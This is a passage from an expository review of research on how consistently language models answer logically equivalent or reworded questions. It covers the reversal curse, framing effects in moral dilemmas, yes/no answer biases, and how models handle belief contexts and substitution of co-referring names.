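| 3 | 8 | 92% | 53% | 51% |
| 4 | 16 | 93% | 31% | 30% |
| 5 | 32 | 90% | 3% | 16% |

The calculation matches GPT-5's results almost exactly for three and four statements. GPT-5 did much worse than expected with two statements. It did better than expected with five, perhaps because it used the logical links to rule out many combinations at once. The low average is therefore weak evidence that listing is especially difficult.

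### Asking for the correct answers and the incorrect ones

If a model picks out the correct options in a multiple-choice question, it has implicitly said that the rest are incorrect. Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, asked for both lists separately. One question was:

If *n* is a whole number and 101 × *n*² is at most 10,000, what is the largest possible value of *n*?

The options were 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. When asked for the correct answers, GPT-4 chose 9, which is right, since 101 × 81 is 8,181 and 101 × 100 is 10,100. When asked for the incorrect answers, it listed 9, 10 and 11. It therefore called 9 both correct and incorrect, and left out 7 and 8, which are also incorrect.

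Ahn and Yin measured the conflict by comparing two sets: the options the model called correct (*D*) and the options it did not call incorrect (*R*). Their score is

1 − 2 × (number of options in both sets) ÷ (size of *D* + size of *R*)

which they multiply by 100. In the example, *D* contains only 9 and *R* contains 7 and 8, so the sets don't overlap and the score is the maximum, 100. If GPT-4 had listed 7, 8 and 10 as incorrect and merely forgotten 11, *R* would have been 9 and 11, and the score would have been 33.

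| Model | Average score on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 |
| Falcon 40B | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80 |

Both omissions and contradictions add to the score, so a score of 40 does not mean that GPT-4 contradicted itself on 40% of questions. The open models' scores also include failures to answer. Ahn and Yin report that these models often returned nothing usable, and two empty lists produce a score of 100.

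The conflict was stable. Repeating the prompts hardly changed the scores, and replacing "correct" with "right" or "appropriate" usually changed them by only a few points. Reminding GPT-4 that the incorrect options are those that differ from the correct ones reduced its score, which suggests that the conflict arose partly because GPT-4 misunderstood the request. Ahn and Yin also connect the conflict to negation, because models with higher scores tended to make more errors on CondaQA, the set of questions about negated Wikipedia passages. The correlation was 0.67, but six models are too few to rule out chance.

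Asking a model for both the correct and the incorrect options can improve its accuracy. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 82.0% when it accepted an answer only if both prompts supported it, compared with 79.5% when it answered repeatedly and took the most common answer. Llama 3 8B gained almost nothing, mainly because it did very badly when asked for the incorrect options.

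### Facts learned in one direction

Models also fail to treat "A is B" and "B is A" as equivalent. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all with the name and description in the same order.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
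|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% right | 0.1% right |
| Name, then description | 50.0% right | 0.0% right |

A model trained on sentences that put a name before a description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name when prompted with the description. Larger models, more data and other training settings did not improve the result.

The other experiments in this section compare a trained model's answers to different wordings, whereas the reversal curse concerns what a model learns from text. Training on "A is B" changes the weights so that the model can recall B from A, but it does little or nothing to help the model recall A from B. When "A is B" is in the prompt, GPT-4 easily infers "B is A". The model can therefore make the inference, but it hasn't stored the fact in a form it can retrieve when given B.

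Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. This evidence is weaker, because GPT-4's training text is unknown and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal information about private individuals. Meta's first Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry.

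*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" isn't always a valid reversal of "A is B". For example, "Whales are mammals" doesn't mean that mammals are whales. Reversing "A is the father of B" requires a different word, such as "child", so a model could fail to reverse it because it hasn't learned that "father" and "child" are inverse relations.

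In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models fail because they haven't learned the inverse relation or because the names come in the opposite order from training. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. For some pairs, the text said that A was the father of B but never that B was the son of A. In the best training conditions, the models correctly answered over 95% of questions such as "Who is the son of A?", which require the inverse relation but still go from A to B, as in training. Accuracy dropped sharply when the questions required going from B to A, except in diffusion language models, which don't generate text from left to right. The models had evidently learned the inverse relation, and the order of the names caused the failure.

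In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-weight model's success on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50% by adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom. Ma and colleagues also prove that a simplified one-layer model trained only on "Alice's husband is Bob" gives "Alice" the same score as every other wife when asked who Bob's wife is. Adding the identity sentences gives "Alice" the highest score. The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which real models do at best approximately.

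A model that answers correctly in both directions may have stored each direction as a separate fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, confirmed that ordinary next-token training gives near 0% accuracy in the reverse direction. Training that hides words anywhere in a sentence and has the model restore them worked better. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, BERT-large reached 86.4% this way, and Gemma 3 4B reached 45.0% with a similar method. When the training never hid the name that came first in a sentence, accuracy fell back to zero.

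Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse, and found them far apart. In Gemma, a simple classifier given the difference between two representations couldn't distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. The models seem to have stored the two directions separately, though they might still be connected in a more complicated way that such a classifier can't detect.

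### Equivalences that ordinary language doesn't respect

Suppose someone sees a slightly damp street and says, "If it rained, it didn't rain hard." This may well be true, but its contrapositive, "If it rained hard, it didn't rain", is absurd because hard rain is still rain.

Introductory logic textbooks avoid the problem by treating "if *p*, then *q*" as a material conditional, which is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. Both sentences about rain then amount to "It didn't rain hard", so they are equivalent. But according to *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024), almost all philosophers and linguists reject this as an account of the ordinary word "if". On the most popular alternative, a conditional is true if *q* holds in all the relevant situations in which *p* holds. In versions that reject contraposition, the relevant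 situations can change with *p*. Given the damp street, the relevant situations in which it rained are ones with light rain. "If it rained hard" makes situations with hard rain relevant, and it rained in all of those.

Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on inferences like the one about rain. The models largely rejected contraposition, as people do. A benchmark that always counts "yes" to a conditional and "no" to its contrapositive as a contradiction would mark some of these sensible answers as errors. The objection is weak for conditionals such as "If it is raining, the ground is wet", whose contrapositive sounds just as true. It also does not affect Gu and Chen's example about rain, which uses the contrapositive as a premise. "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" and "It is raining" together imply that the ground is wet. This step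 is a form of modus tollens (if *p* then *q*; not *q*; therefore not *p*), which is uncontroversial for simple statements like these.

Holliday and colleagues also found a conflict that doesn't depend on which theory of "if" is correct. They gave models the premise "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue must have been there", added a second premise, and asked whether it followed that Mary was not at the wedding.

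| Second premise | Typical answer from the inconsistent models |
|---|---|
| "It's not the case that Sue must have been at the wedding" | Yes, it follows |
| "Sue might not have been there" | No, it doesn't follow |

The same models accepted that "might not" and "not must" each follow from the other, so they should have given the same answer to both versions. Humans judge the answer to be "no" in both cases, since uncertainty about whether Sue was there doesn't establish that Mary stayed away. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise from modus tollens, which only the "not must" version resembles in form.

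GPT-4 models made a similar mistake with "either … or". Holliday and colleagues asked the leading models the three related questions in a single conversation to test whether using separate prompts had caused the inconsistency. The answers still conflicted much of the time, and how often depended on the order of the questions.

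## Do equivalent framings change judgements and decisions?

Framing effects in people, such as the job applicant's response to success and failure rates, provide a baseline for judging models. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gave the best-known demonstration. It asked students to choose between two programmes against a hypothetical disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

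| Programme | Lives-saved version | Chose it | Deaths version | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 400 people will die | 22% |
| Risky | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody | 28% | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die | 78% |

The two versions offer the same programmes, because if 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die. Yet support for the programme with the certain outcome fell by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They explained it as a tendency to avoid risk when thinking about gains and accept it when thinking about losses. Each student read only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if every student had answered both versions and the totals had stayed the same, at least half would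 have changed their choice.

People can avoid such mistakes when the comparison is easy to see. In another experiment, 73% of students made a pair of choices that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. When the researchers showed a different group of 86 people the combined outcomes, everyone preferred an alternative with the same odds but a $250 win and a $750 loss. In most tests of models, the comparison is hard to see, as it was for the first group, because the model sees one version at a time.

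### Should they, or should they not?

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested whether framing affects moral judgements. They gave 23 models 14 dilemmas from fields such as medicine, finance and war, and collected 39,975 decisions. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just worked at a business that would be easy to break into. The model had to agree or disagree with a proposal presented in four framings.

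To compare the answers, Elkins and Chun count a model as endorsing an act if it agrees that someone should do it or disagrees that they should not. The table shows average endorsement rates across all 14 dilemmas, with wording from the robbery dilemma as an example.

| Proposal | Answer counted as endorsement | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
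| "They should rob the store" | Agree | 25% | 31% | 29% |
| "They should not rob the store" | Disagree | 40% | 27% | 80% |
| "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store" | Agree | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store" | Disagree | 61% | 49% | 97% |

A model's instability on a dilemma is then

highest endorsement rate − lowest endorsement rate

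across the four framings. It is 0 if the framing makes no difference and 1 if the judgement reverses completely. The average was 0.52 overall, 0.36 for both commercial groups and 0.81 for the small open models. Grok 4.1 scored 0.48 without reasoning and 0.23 with it.

Elkins and Chun report that some models endorsed acts 80–97% of the time even when asked whether someone should not do them. These figures are the averages for the eight small open models in the second and fourth rows, and they measure how often the models disagreed with a negative proposal. In plain answers, the small models agreed with "should" 29% of the time and with "should not" 20% of the time, so they usually disagreed with both. A model that always answered "disagree" would get the maximum instability score of 1, but it would be odd to say that it endorsed robbery. The small models may have overlooked "not", as some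 models do in factual questions, or they may have favoured the answer "disagree". If a model opposes the act, both explanations predict that it will disagree with both "should" and "should not".

### Are the four framings equivalent?

Elkins and Chun (2026) qualified their claim of equivalence in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, a companion audit of 16 models. "They should do it" and "They should not do it" can't both be right, but both can be wrong. Someone who thinks that donating a kidney to a stranger is admirable but optional will reject both "You should donate" and "You should not donate". This view is coherent, but the scoring would give it the maximum instability.

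Elkins and Chun reply that models almost never take this middle position. Two annotators read 198 responses, including the models' reasons, and found only one that treated the act as permissible but not required. This makes the objection less important, though requiring a model to answer "agree" or "disagree" does little to elicit a third possibility.

The two longer framings also change more than "should" to "should not". "They should rob the store" leaves open whether the family could find the money another way, while "even if it means they must rob the store" rules that out. A person could reject the robbery in the first case and accept it as a last resort in the second. The fourth proposal begins "They should not save their daughter", which many people would reject before considering the robbery.

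The annotators' readings greatly reduce the effect. Of 102 responses that the scoring counted as endorsements, 39 (38%) were not, and in 25 of those 39 the model opposed the act. Models had to give their decision before their reasons, and in 13% of all responses the two conflicted. The table compares the small open models' scores in the companion audit with the annotators' estimates for all 16 models.

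| Proposal | Small open models, automatic scoring | All models, annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 24% | 34% |
| Should not do it | 77% | 26% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it requires the act | 100% | 42% |

The two columns cover different sets of models, but the annotators also found similar rates of genuine endorsement in all three groups (32–36%) when the proposal was negative. So the scoring produced most of the small models' apparent endorsement of acts such as robbery. The small models' answers are still unreliable, since the decision and the reasons conflicted in 32% of their responses.

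Some contradictions are harder to explain away. In the robbery dilemma, US commercial models rejected the claim that the family should not rob the store 98% of the time. But they always agreed that the family should not save the daughter if it meant robbing the store. No view of the robbery is consistent with both answers. Elkins and Chun don't report the annotators' results for this dilemma separately, so there could still be a problem with the recorded decisions. The two audits also share their dilemmas and most of their models, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

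### A preference for "yes" or "no"

A preference for one answer word can look like a change of mind when the question is reversed. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, tested this with yes-or-no questions. They replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, and added phrases that invited agreement mildly or strongly. Models had particular trouble with antonyms, and many answered "yes" more often when the question invited agreement. Some of these tendencies were already present in pretrained models, and further training didn't fully remove them. (Antonyms provide a clean test only when there is no middle ground. A shop that isn't open is closed, but a person who isn't tall need not be short.)

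Inviting agreement affects newer models differently than older ones. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about personal decisions such as what to name a cat, and tested both options so that a model's own preference would cancel out. Replacing "Is Luna the better choice?" with "Luna is the better choice, right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Newer models still react to what the user wants, however. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by an average of 24 points. Ending "Luna is the better choice" with "maybe?" also produced much more agreement than ending it with "right?"

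Parikh's results depend on which question is treated as neutral. When the comparison was "Should I go with Luna?", adding "right?" lowered agreement in both old and new models. Framing experiments generally have this problem because no wording is inherently neutral.

Models differ in whether they lean towards "yes" or "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found a tendency to answer "no", even when "no" meant agreeing. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) tested 14 models as judges with positive and negated versions of the same question. Some model families leaned towards agreement and others towards rejection.

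Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these preferences from the models' moral views. Ten recent models answered questions about whether they approved of or opposed a course of action, with "yes" and "no" in either order. When "yes" came first and extended reasoning was off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed a course of action 91 points less often if "yes" expressed the endorsement than if "no" did. About 70 of those points came from the word itself and 21 from its position. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a similar bias of 74 points, was also the least stable commercial model in both of Elkins and Chun's audits. This suggests that the audits partly measured a preference for negative answers.

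A model can still be biased even if its answers differ little between "approve" and "oppose". GPT-5.6 Luna showed a difference of only 8 points when the answer labels were "yes" and "no". When Huang replaced them with A and B, the model leaned 42 points towards the affirmative answer, whether that meant approving or opposing. With more reasoning, that lean fell to 22 points.

The biases were strongest when a model had little preference between the two courses of action. Huang also had models explain their decisions without fixed answer options, and used other models to classify the responses. These decisions agreed well with the models' earlier ratings on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87), so the models' moral views seem more stable than their yes-or-no answers. People may be less prone to these biases. Huang cites a 2025 experiment by Cheung, Maier and Lieder in which models' yes-no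 bias far exceeded human sensitivity to framing.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

When a decision depends on an unknown fact, an experimenter can specify exactly when a model should act. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models this way in three domains, with 500 cases in each. The models assessed whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

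Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely the fact was: one wanted a number, one a choice among ranges, and one a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Another asked for a decision without further guidance, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 came in groups of three that should lead to the same decision:

| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
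| Costs | Missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one |
| Bet | Accepting wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not |

Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. The bet gains 2*p* points on average and loses 1 − *p*, so it is worth taking when 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one-third. The costs give the same calculation. For any ratio *r*, the threshold is

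*t* = 1 ÷ (*r* + 1)

Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

If a doctor has a settled estimate of a patient's risk, someone who learns that estimate from one question should be able to predict the doctor's other answers. Smolin and Wilder tested whether this works for models. They assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, *z*, lay behind all 16 of a model's answers about a case. This number represents the model's degree of belief that, for example, the patient has the disease. The probability that the model acts on prompt *j* is given by

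logit(probability of acting) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*)

where logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x* ÷ (1 − *x*). The number α*ⱼ* sets how readily the model acts on that prompt, and β*ⱼ*, which must be positive, sets how sharply its decision depends on *z*. If α*ⱼ* is 1.39 and β*ⱼ* is 2, the model acts 20% of the time when *z* is 0.2, half the time when it is one-third, and 80% of the time when it is 0.5. The model's numerical probability estimates are assumed to vary around *z*, which ties the hidden number to an ordinary probability scale.

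Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. They estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ordered correctly (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The most capable models scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, the single numerical estimate had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Using two hidden numbers instead of one gave no detectable improvement.

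Some of the remaining disagreement comes from chance. Models wrote out their reasoning before each answer. In a further experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, about half of the variation in probability estimates for the same case came from differences in this reasoning. Predictions were usually better when all the answers followed from the same reasoning.

### How capability affects framing

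High concordance doesn't rule out framing effects. Suppose a model screens patients above 30% when it receives a threshold but accepts the equivalent bet only above 60%. It still ranks the patients in the same order under both framings, so its concordance could be high. Smolin and Wilder therefore also calculated the value of *z* at which each model was equally likely to act or not, and compared it with the threshold in the instructions.

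GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models shown in detail, stayed close to the instructed thresholds under all three framings. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B followed them less well, and weaker models' thresholds shifted with the framing. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision under another framing. This may not be a mistake, because the three framings are equivalent only for someone who cares about average gains and losses. A person who dislikes risk can reasonably refuse a bet with a small positive average return. In the disease problem, by contrast, both versions describe the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so no attitude to risk justifies switching.

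Among these nine models, the more capable ones tended to show smaller framing effects, at least when the instructions determined the right decision. For moral dilemmas, however, Huang found that neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its biases. Reasoning may explain part of the difference, since all of Smolin and Wilder's prompts asked for it, while the largest biases Huang found occurred with reasoning switched off. The prompts also differed in what they varied. In the kidney cases, the option to act always came first and the question was never reversed, so a preference for the first option would have shifted the thresholds without producing contradictory answers.

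The experiment covers only yes-or-no unknowns and single decisions. One number is enough to describe a degree of belief about a yes-or-no unknown, but many questions have several possible answers that constrain each other. In one of the Werewolf games, for example, the model takes the position of one player, and two of the six other players still alive are werewolves. The probabilities it gives for each of the six being a werewolf should add up to 2. A model could answer all 16 prompts about each player consistently and still give every player a 60% chance, which adds up to 3.6 werewolves.

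## Do models notice when swapping names changes the meaning?

Some substitutions look like synonym swaps but change what a sentence means, so a model that treats the two versions alike is mistaken. The standard examples replace one of a person's names with another.

In the Superman stories, the reporter Lois Lane doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* discusses this argument about her:

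- Superman is Clark Kent.
- Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly.
- Therefore, Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent can fly.

The premises are true and the conclusion seems false. The argument relies on a rule of classical logic under which a true sentence stays true when one expression is replaced by another that stands for the same thing. For example, if "Superman is in Metropolis" is true, so is "Clark Kent is in Metropolis", whether or not anyone realises they are the same man. The rule seems to fail after "believes that" because the truth of the sentence depends on how Lois thinks of the man as well as on who he is. Philosophers call such a position a referentially opaque context. Verbs such as "wants" and "hopes" also create these contexts.

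Many of these sentences have a second reading on which the swap is harmless. Zhang and Davidson, in *Interpreting referential noun phrases in belief reports*, use the example of Julie, who believes that Elizabeth's poem will win a competition. On the *de re* reading, "Elizabeth's poem" is the speaker's description, so Julie need not know who wrote the poem, and any other description of the same poem would do. On the *de dicto* reading, Julie herself thinks of it as Elizabeth's poem, so swapping the description can change the meaning.

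### Why opaque contexts rule out fixed meanings

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) asked whether language models can learn meanings that change with context. They call a language strongly transparent if every expression has the same meaning in every context. Arithmetic works this way, since "2 + 3" stands for 5 in any sum.

Their proof that English is not strongly transparent assumes that the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts. Let *e* be a name, *l* the words to its left and *r* the words to its right, and let *M* give the meaning that each part has in the sentence. Then for some function *f*,

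*M*(*l e r*) = *f*(*M*(*l*), *M*(*e*), *M*(*r*))

In "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero", *l* is "Lois Lane believes", *e* is "Superman" and *r* is "is a hero". Now suppose that English were strongly transparent:

1. "Superman" would mean the same in this sentence as it does alone, and so would "Clark Kent".
2. Alone, the two names have the same meaning, because they stand for the same man. They would therefore have the same meaning in the sentence.
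3. The words on either side would also keep their meanings when the name changed.
4. The function *f* would then have the same three inputs for both sentences, so the sentences would have the same meaning.

But one of the sentences can be true while the other is false, so English can't be strongly transparent.

The second step is disputable. Someone who thinks "Superman" and "Clark Kent" differ in meaning even on their own can say that words like "believes" don't change any meanings. Wu and colleagues instead adopt the view that an expression ordinarily means just what it refers to, and that words like "believes" switch it to a finer meaning.

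The proof matters because Merrill, Goldberg, Schwartz and Smith had proved in 2021 that equivalence is learnable in every strongly transparent language, provided the learner can check whether two expressions have the same meaning in a given context. That guarantee doesn't extend to languages with opaque contexts, though some of those may be learnable too.

### A logic language with shifting meanings

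To see what real training achieves, Wu and colleagues invented a language made of T (true), F (false), "and", "or", "not" and brackets. They trained two small models from scratch on 819.2 million equations between sentences of equal truth value, such as "(T and F) = (F or F)". One model was built like GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and the other like RoBERTa, which fills in missing tokens. Neither T nor F appeared as a whole sentence, so the training text never directly stated whether a sentence was true.

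They then froze each model and trained a simple classifier to decide whether two new sentences were equivalent, using the model's internal representations of them. The classifier was right 98.8% of the time with the GPT-2-style model, compared with 50% for guessing.

This success depended on the form of the training text. For every equation *a* = *b* in the text, Wu and colleagues also included *b* = *a*, *a* = *a* and *b* = *b*. Without *a* = *a* and *b* = *b*, accuracy fell to about 50%. Ordinary text lacks this regularity, since writers rarely state that a thing is itself.

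In a second version of the language, "(not T)" also made every T in the expression joined to it mean false. For example, "((not T) or T)" is true in the original language because it means "false or true". In the second version, the whole sentence is false because the last T also means false. A matching rule applied to "(not F)".

The researchers trained new models on this version and tested them in three ways: with the simple classifier, with a classifier that could weight some tokens more than others, and without a classifier, by having the model fill in a missing truth value.

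| Model and test | Fixed meanings | Context-dependent meanings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, simple classifier | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-2 style, weighted classifier | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-2 style, filling in the value | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| RoBERTa style, simple classifier | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| RoBERTa style, weighted classifier | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| RoBERTa style, filling in the value | 95.4% | 50.4% |

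Context-dependence hurt both models, but the GPT-2-style model still did far better than chance. The size of its drop is uncertain. One of the five runs behind the 82.5% got stuck near 50%, so the other four must have averaged about 91%. The second version of the language also requires the model to find each "(not T)" and work out how far its effect reaches. Some of the drop may come from that added difficulty rather than from context-dependence itself.

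### Yuri Gagarin and the first person in space

For the English test, Wu and colleagues paired names with descriptions. "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" refer to the same man, but someone else could have flown first, so the two expressions differ in intension. This test is less demanding than one with "Superman" and "Clark Kent" because, on a widely held view, two names for one man refer to him in every possible situation, and only a hyperintensional standard separates them.

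"He speaks Lao" is equivalent to "He speaks the official language of Laos", but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" is not equivalent to "She wants to meet the first person in space", because she could want to meet Gagarin as a neighbor without knowing that he has been to space. The Gagarin pair illustrates the design; the test items came from five kinds of fact, including official languages, religions and capital cities. The researchers kept only facts that the model could complete correctly in a fill-in-the-blank query, so a failure can't be due to the model not knowing, for example, that Lao is the official language of Laos.

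The models were GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion weights, and BERT-large. A classifier again predicted from their internal representations whether two sentences were equivalent. It was right every time on simple sentences.

This perfect score is weak evidence, because a classifier could reach it by learning which verbs belong to which group, without using the names. Every pair with "wants" or "hopes" was non-equivalent, and every pair with "speaks" or "begins" was equivalent.

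Wu and colleagues therefore joined two clauses, one with each kind of verb, and changed the expression in only one of them. Each row of the table shows a change to the sentence "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin".

| Change | Equivalent to the original? |
|---|---|
| "Lao" becomes "the official language of Laos" | Yes |
| "Yuri Gagarin" becomes "the first person in space" | No |

All the sentences now contain both "speaks" and "wants", so the classifier has to detect which expression changed and connect it to the right verb. Its accuracy fell to 50.4% with GPT-2-XL and 51.0% with BERT-large. These scores are more informative than the perfect ones because the classifier can't find the answer just by looking for a verb.

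The classifier's answers were almost unrelated to whether swapping the names changed the meaning. With GPT-2-XL, it answered "equivalent" for 85.3% of the equivalent pairs and 84.5% of the non-equivalent ones. With BERT-large, the figures were 72.4% and 70.4%.

Wu and colleagues also compared the representations directly. If a model registers opacity, the representations of "wants" pairs should differ more than those of "speaks" pairs. They found no significant difference of this kind in either model.

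### How much the failure proves

A classifier can fail to detect something a model has learned. In the logic language with fixed meanings, the simple classifier scored at chance with the RoBERTa-style model, yet the same model filled in truth values correctly 95.4% of the time. Wu and colleagues didn't run a comparable test in English, so GPT-2-XL and BERT-large may have represented opacity in a form the classifier couldn't detect. The classifier also had to identify which clause changed, and the study doesn't report whether it could.

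Training the models themselves further on up to 10,000 examples made no difference, but with more examples accuracy eventually approached 100%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned to represent opacity or may have found a subtler shortcut.

There is no human baseline either. Wu and colleagues expect that untrained people would also tend to call the "wants" pairs equivalent, though they think the task would be fairly easy to teach. That answer is justified on the *de re* reading, where "the first person in space" is just the speaker's way of identifying Gagarin, so the woman who wants to meet him does want to meet the first person in space. The answer key assumes the *de dicto* reading. Kamath and Bradford (2023), in *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?*, cite an experiment in which English speakers accepted *de dicto* readings more robustly,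 so this assumption is reasonable, though the *de re* reading is also possible.

In their own experiment, Kamath and Bradford found some sensitivity to these verbs in a version of RoBERTa. They used pairs of sentences such as "Mary believes that a dentist is singing. I met her", and compared the model's scores for "Mary" and "a dentist" as the person the speaker met. On the *de dicto* reading, there may be no real dentist to meet. The model favoured "Mary" more after verbs like "believes" than after verbs like "sees", and more after "a dentist" than after "that dentist".

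But the model didn't combine these two clues correctly. "That dentist" should refer to a real person whatever the verb, so changing "sees" to "believes" should matter less there, yet it mattered at least as much.

### Name swaps in chatbots

GPT-2-XL dates from 2019 and BERT-large from 2018. No published substitution test seems to report scores for any model from 2025 or 2026. In *Semantics of Intensional Contexts and Generative AI*, Baryshnikov (2025) notes that little has been written on the subject. His experiment measured how similarly BERT represents the word "unicorn" in two places in one sentence.

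The direct evidence on chatbots consists of examples. In *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed*, Saba (2024) gave a model short texts and asked what followed from them. In one text, Mary teaches her little brother that 7 + 9 = 16. The model concluded that she had taught him that 7 + 9 = √256. This is clearly wrong, because a child can learn that 7 + 9 = 16 without having heard of square roots. The case is also hyperintensional, because 16 and √256 are the same number in every possible situation.

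Other examples are weaker. Saba also counts it as an error to infer that Mary told her friends about the capital of Spain if she told them about Madrid, but that inference is fine on the *de re* reading. Saba doesn't name the model or report how many examples it handled correctly, so we can't calculate an error rate from the failures.

*Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 treated "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" as interchangeable after "perhaps". The swap turns a sensible doubt about whether Aristotle taught Alexander into the absurd suggestion that Alexander's tutor was not Alexander's tutor.

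Saba argues that such errors are inevitable because neural networks are "purely extensional", meaning they can register only what an expression refers to. Wu and colleagues' logic experiment counts against this, since a small network learned many meanings that shift with context. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) also casts doubt on Saba's claim, because its language models scored 15.2% lower at finding what a phrase refers to than at rewriting the phrase as a formula, whereas people did better at finding the referent. However, rewriting a phrase resembles translation and doesn't require a model to recognise when a swap is unsafe.

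The closest benchmark with scores for a chatbot tests descriptions that can refer to different people or things at different times. *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2023) used sentences such as "In 2010, the pope was a native speaker of German". Here "the pope" could mean the pope in 2010 (Benedict, a German) or the pope when the study appeared (Francis, an Argentine). Since people don't change their native language, it must mean Benedict. In other items, the description referred to whoever or whatever fitted it at the time of speaking. The prompts included all the facts needed to decide.

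GPT-4 chose the right reading 83.2% of the time when it reasoned step by step. It was right on 99% of the items like the one about Benedict, but on only 67% of the items that needed the present-day reading. When it had to answer before reasoning, its accuracy on the present-day items fell to 20%. GPT-4 could therefore interpret a description relative to another time, but it did so even when the facts ruled that reading out. The test contained no belief verbs, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4 would interpret descriptions relative to another person's beliefs.

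### When a model corrects a belief it should report

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called KaBLE and used it to test newer models on a related skill, keeping what someone believes separate from what is true. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is "yes" whether X is true or false.

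The study's published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy on users' beliefs fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the beliefs were false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did better with other people's beliefs than with the user's, and the leaderboard for *Belief in the Machine* gives averages of 80.7% and 54.4%, respectively.

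The question in this task repeats X word for word, with nothing substituted, so the answer should be "yes" even if only identical wording counts as the same. A model could pass by matching the repeated words and still wrongly swap "Superman" for "Clark Kent". The low scores show a different problem. Models' answers are affected by whether X is true, when they should depend only on what the user has just written.

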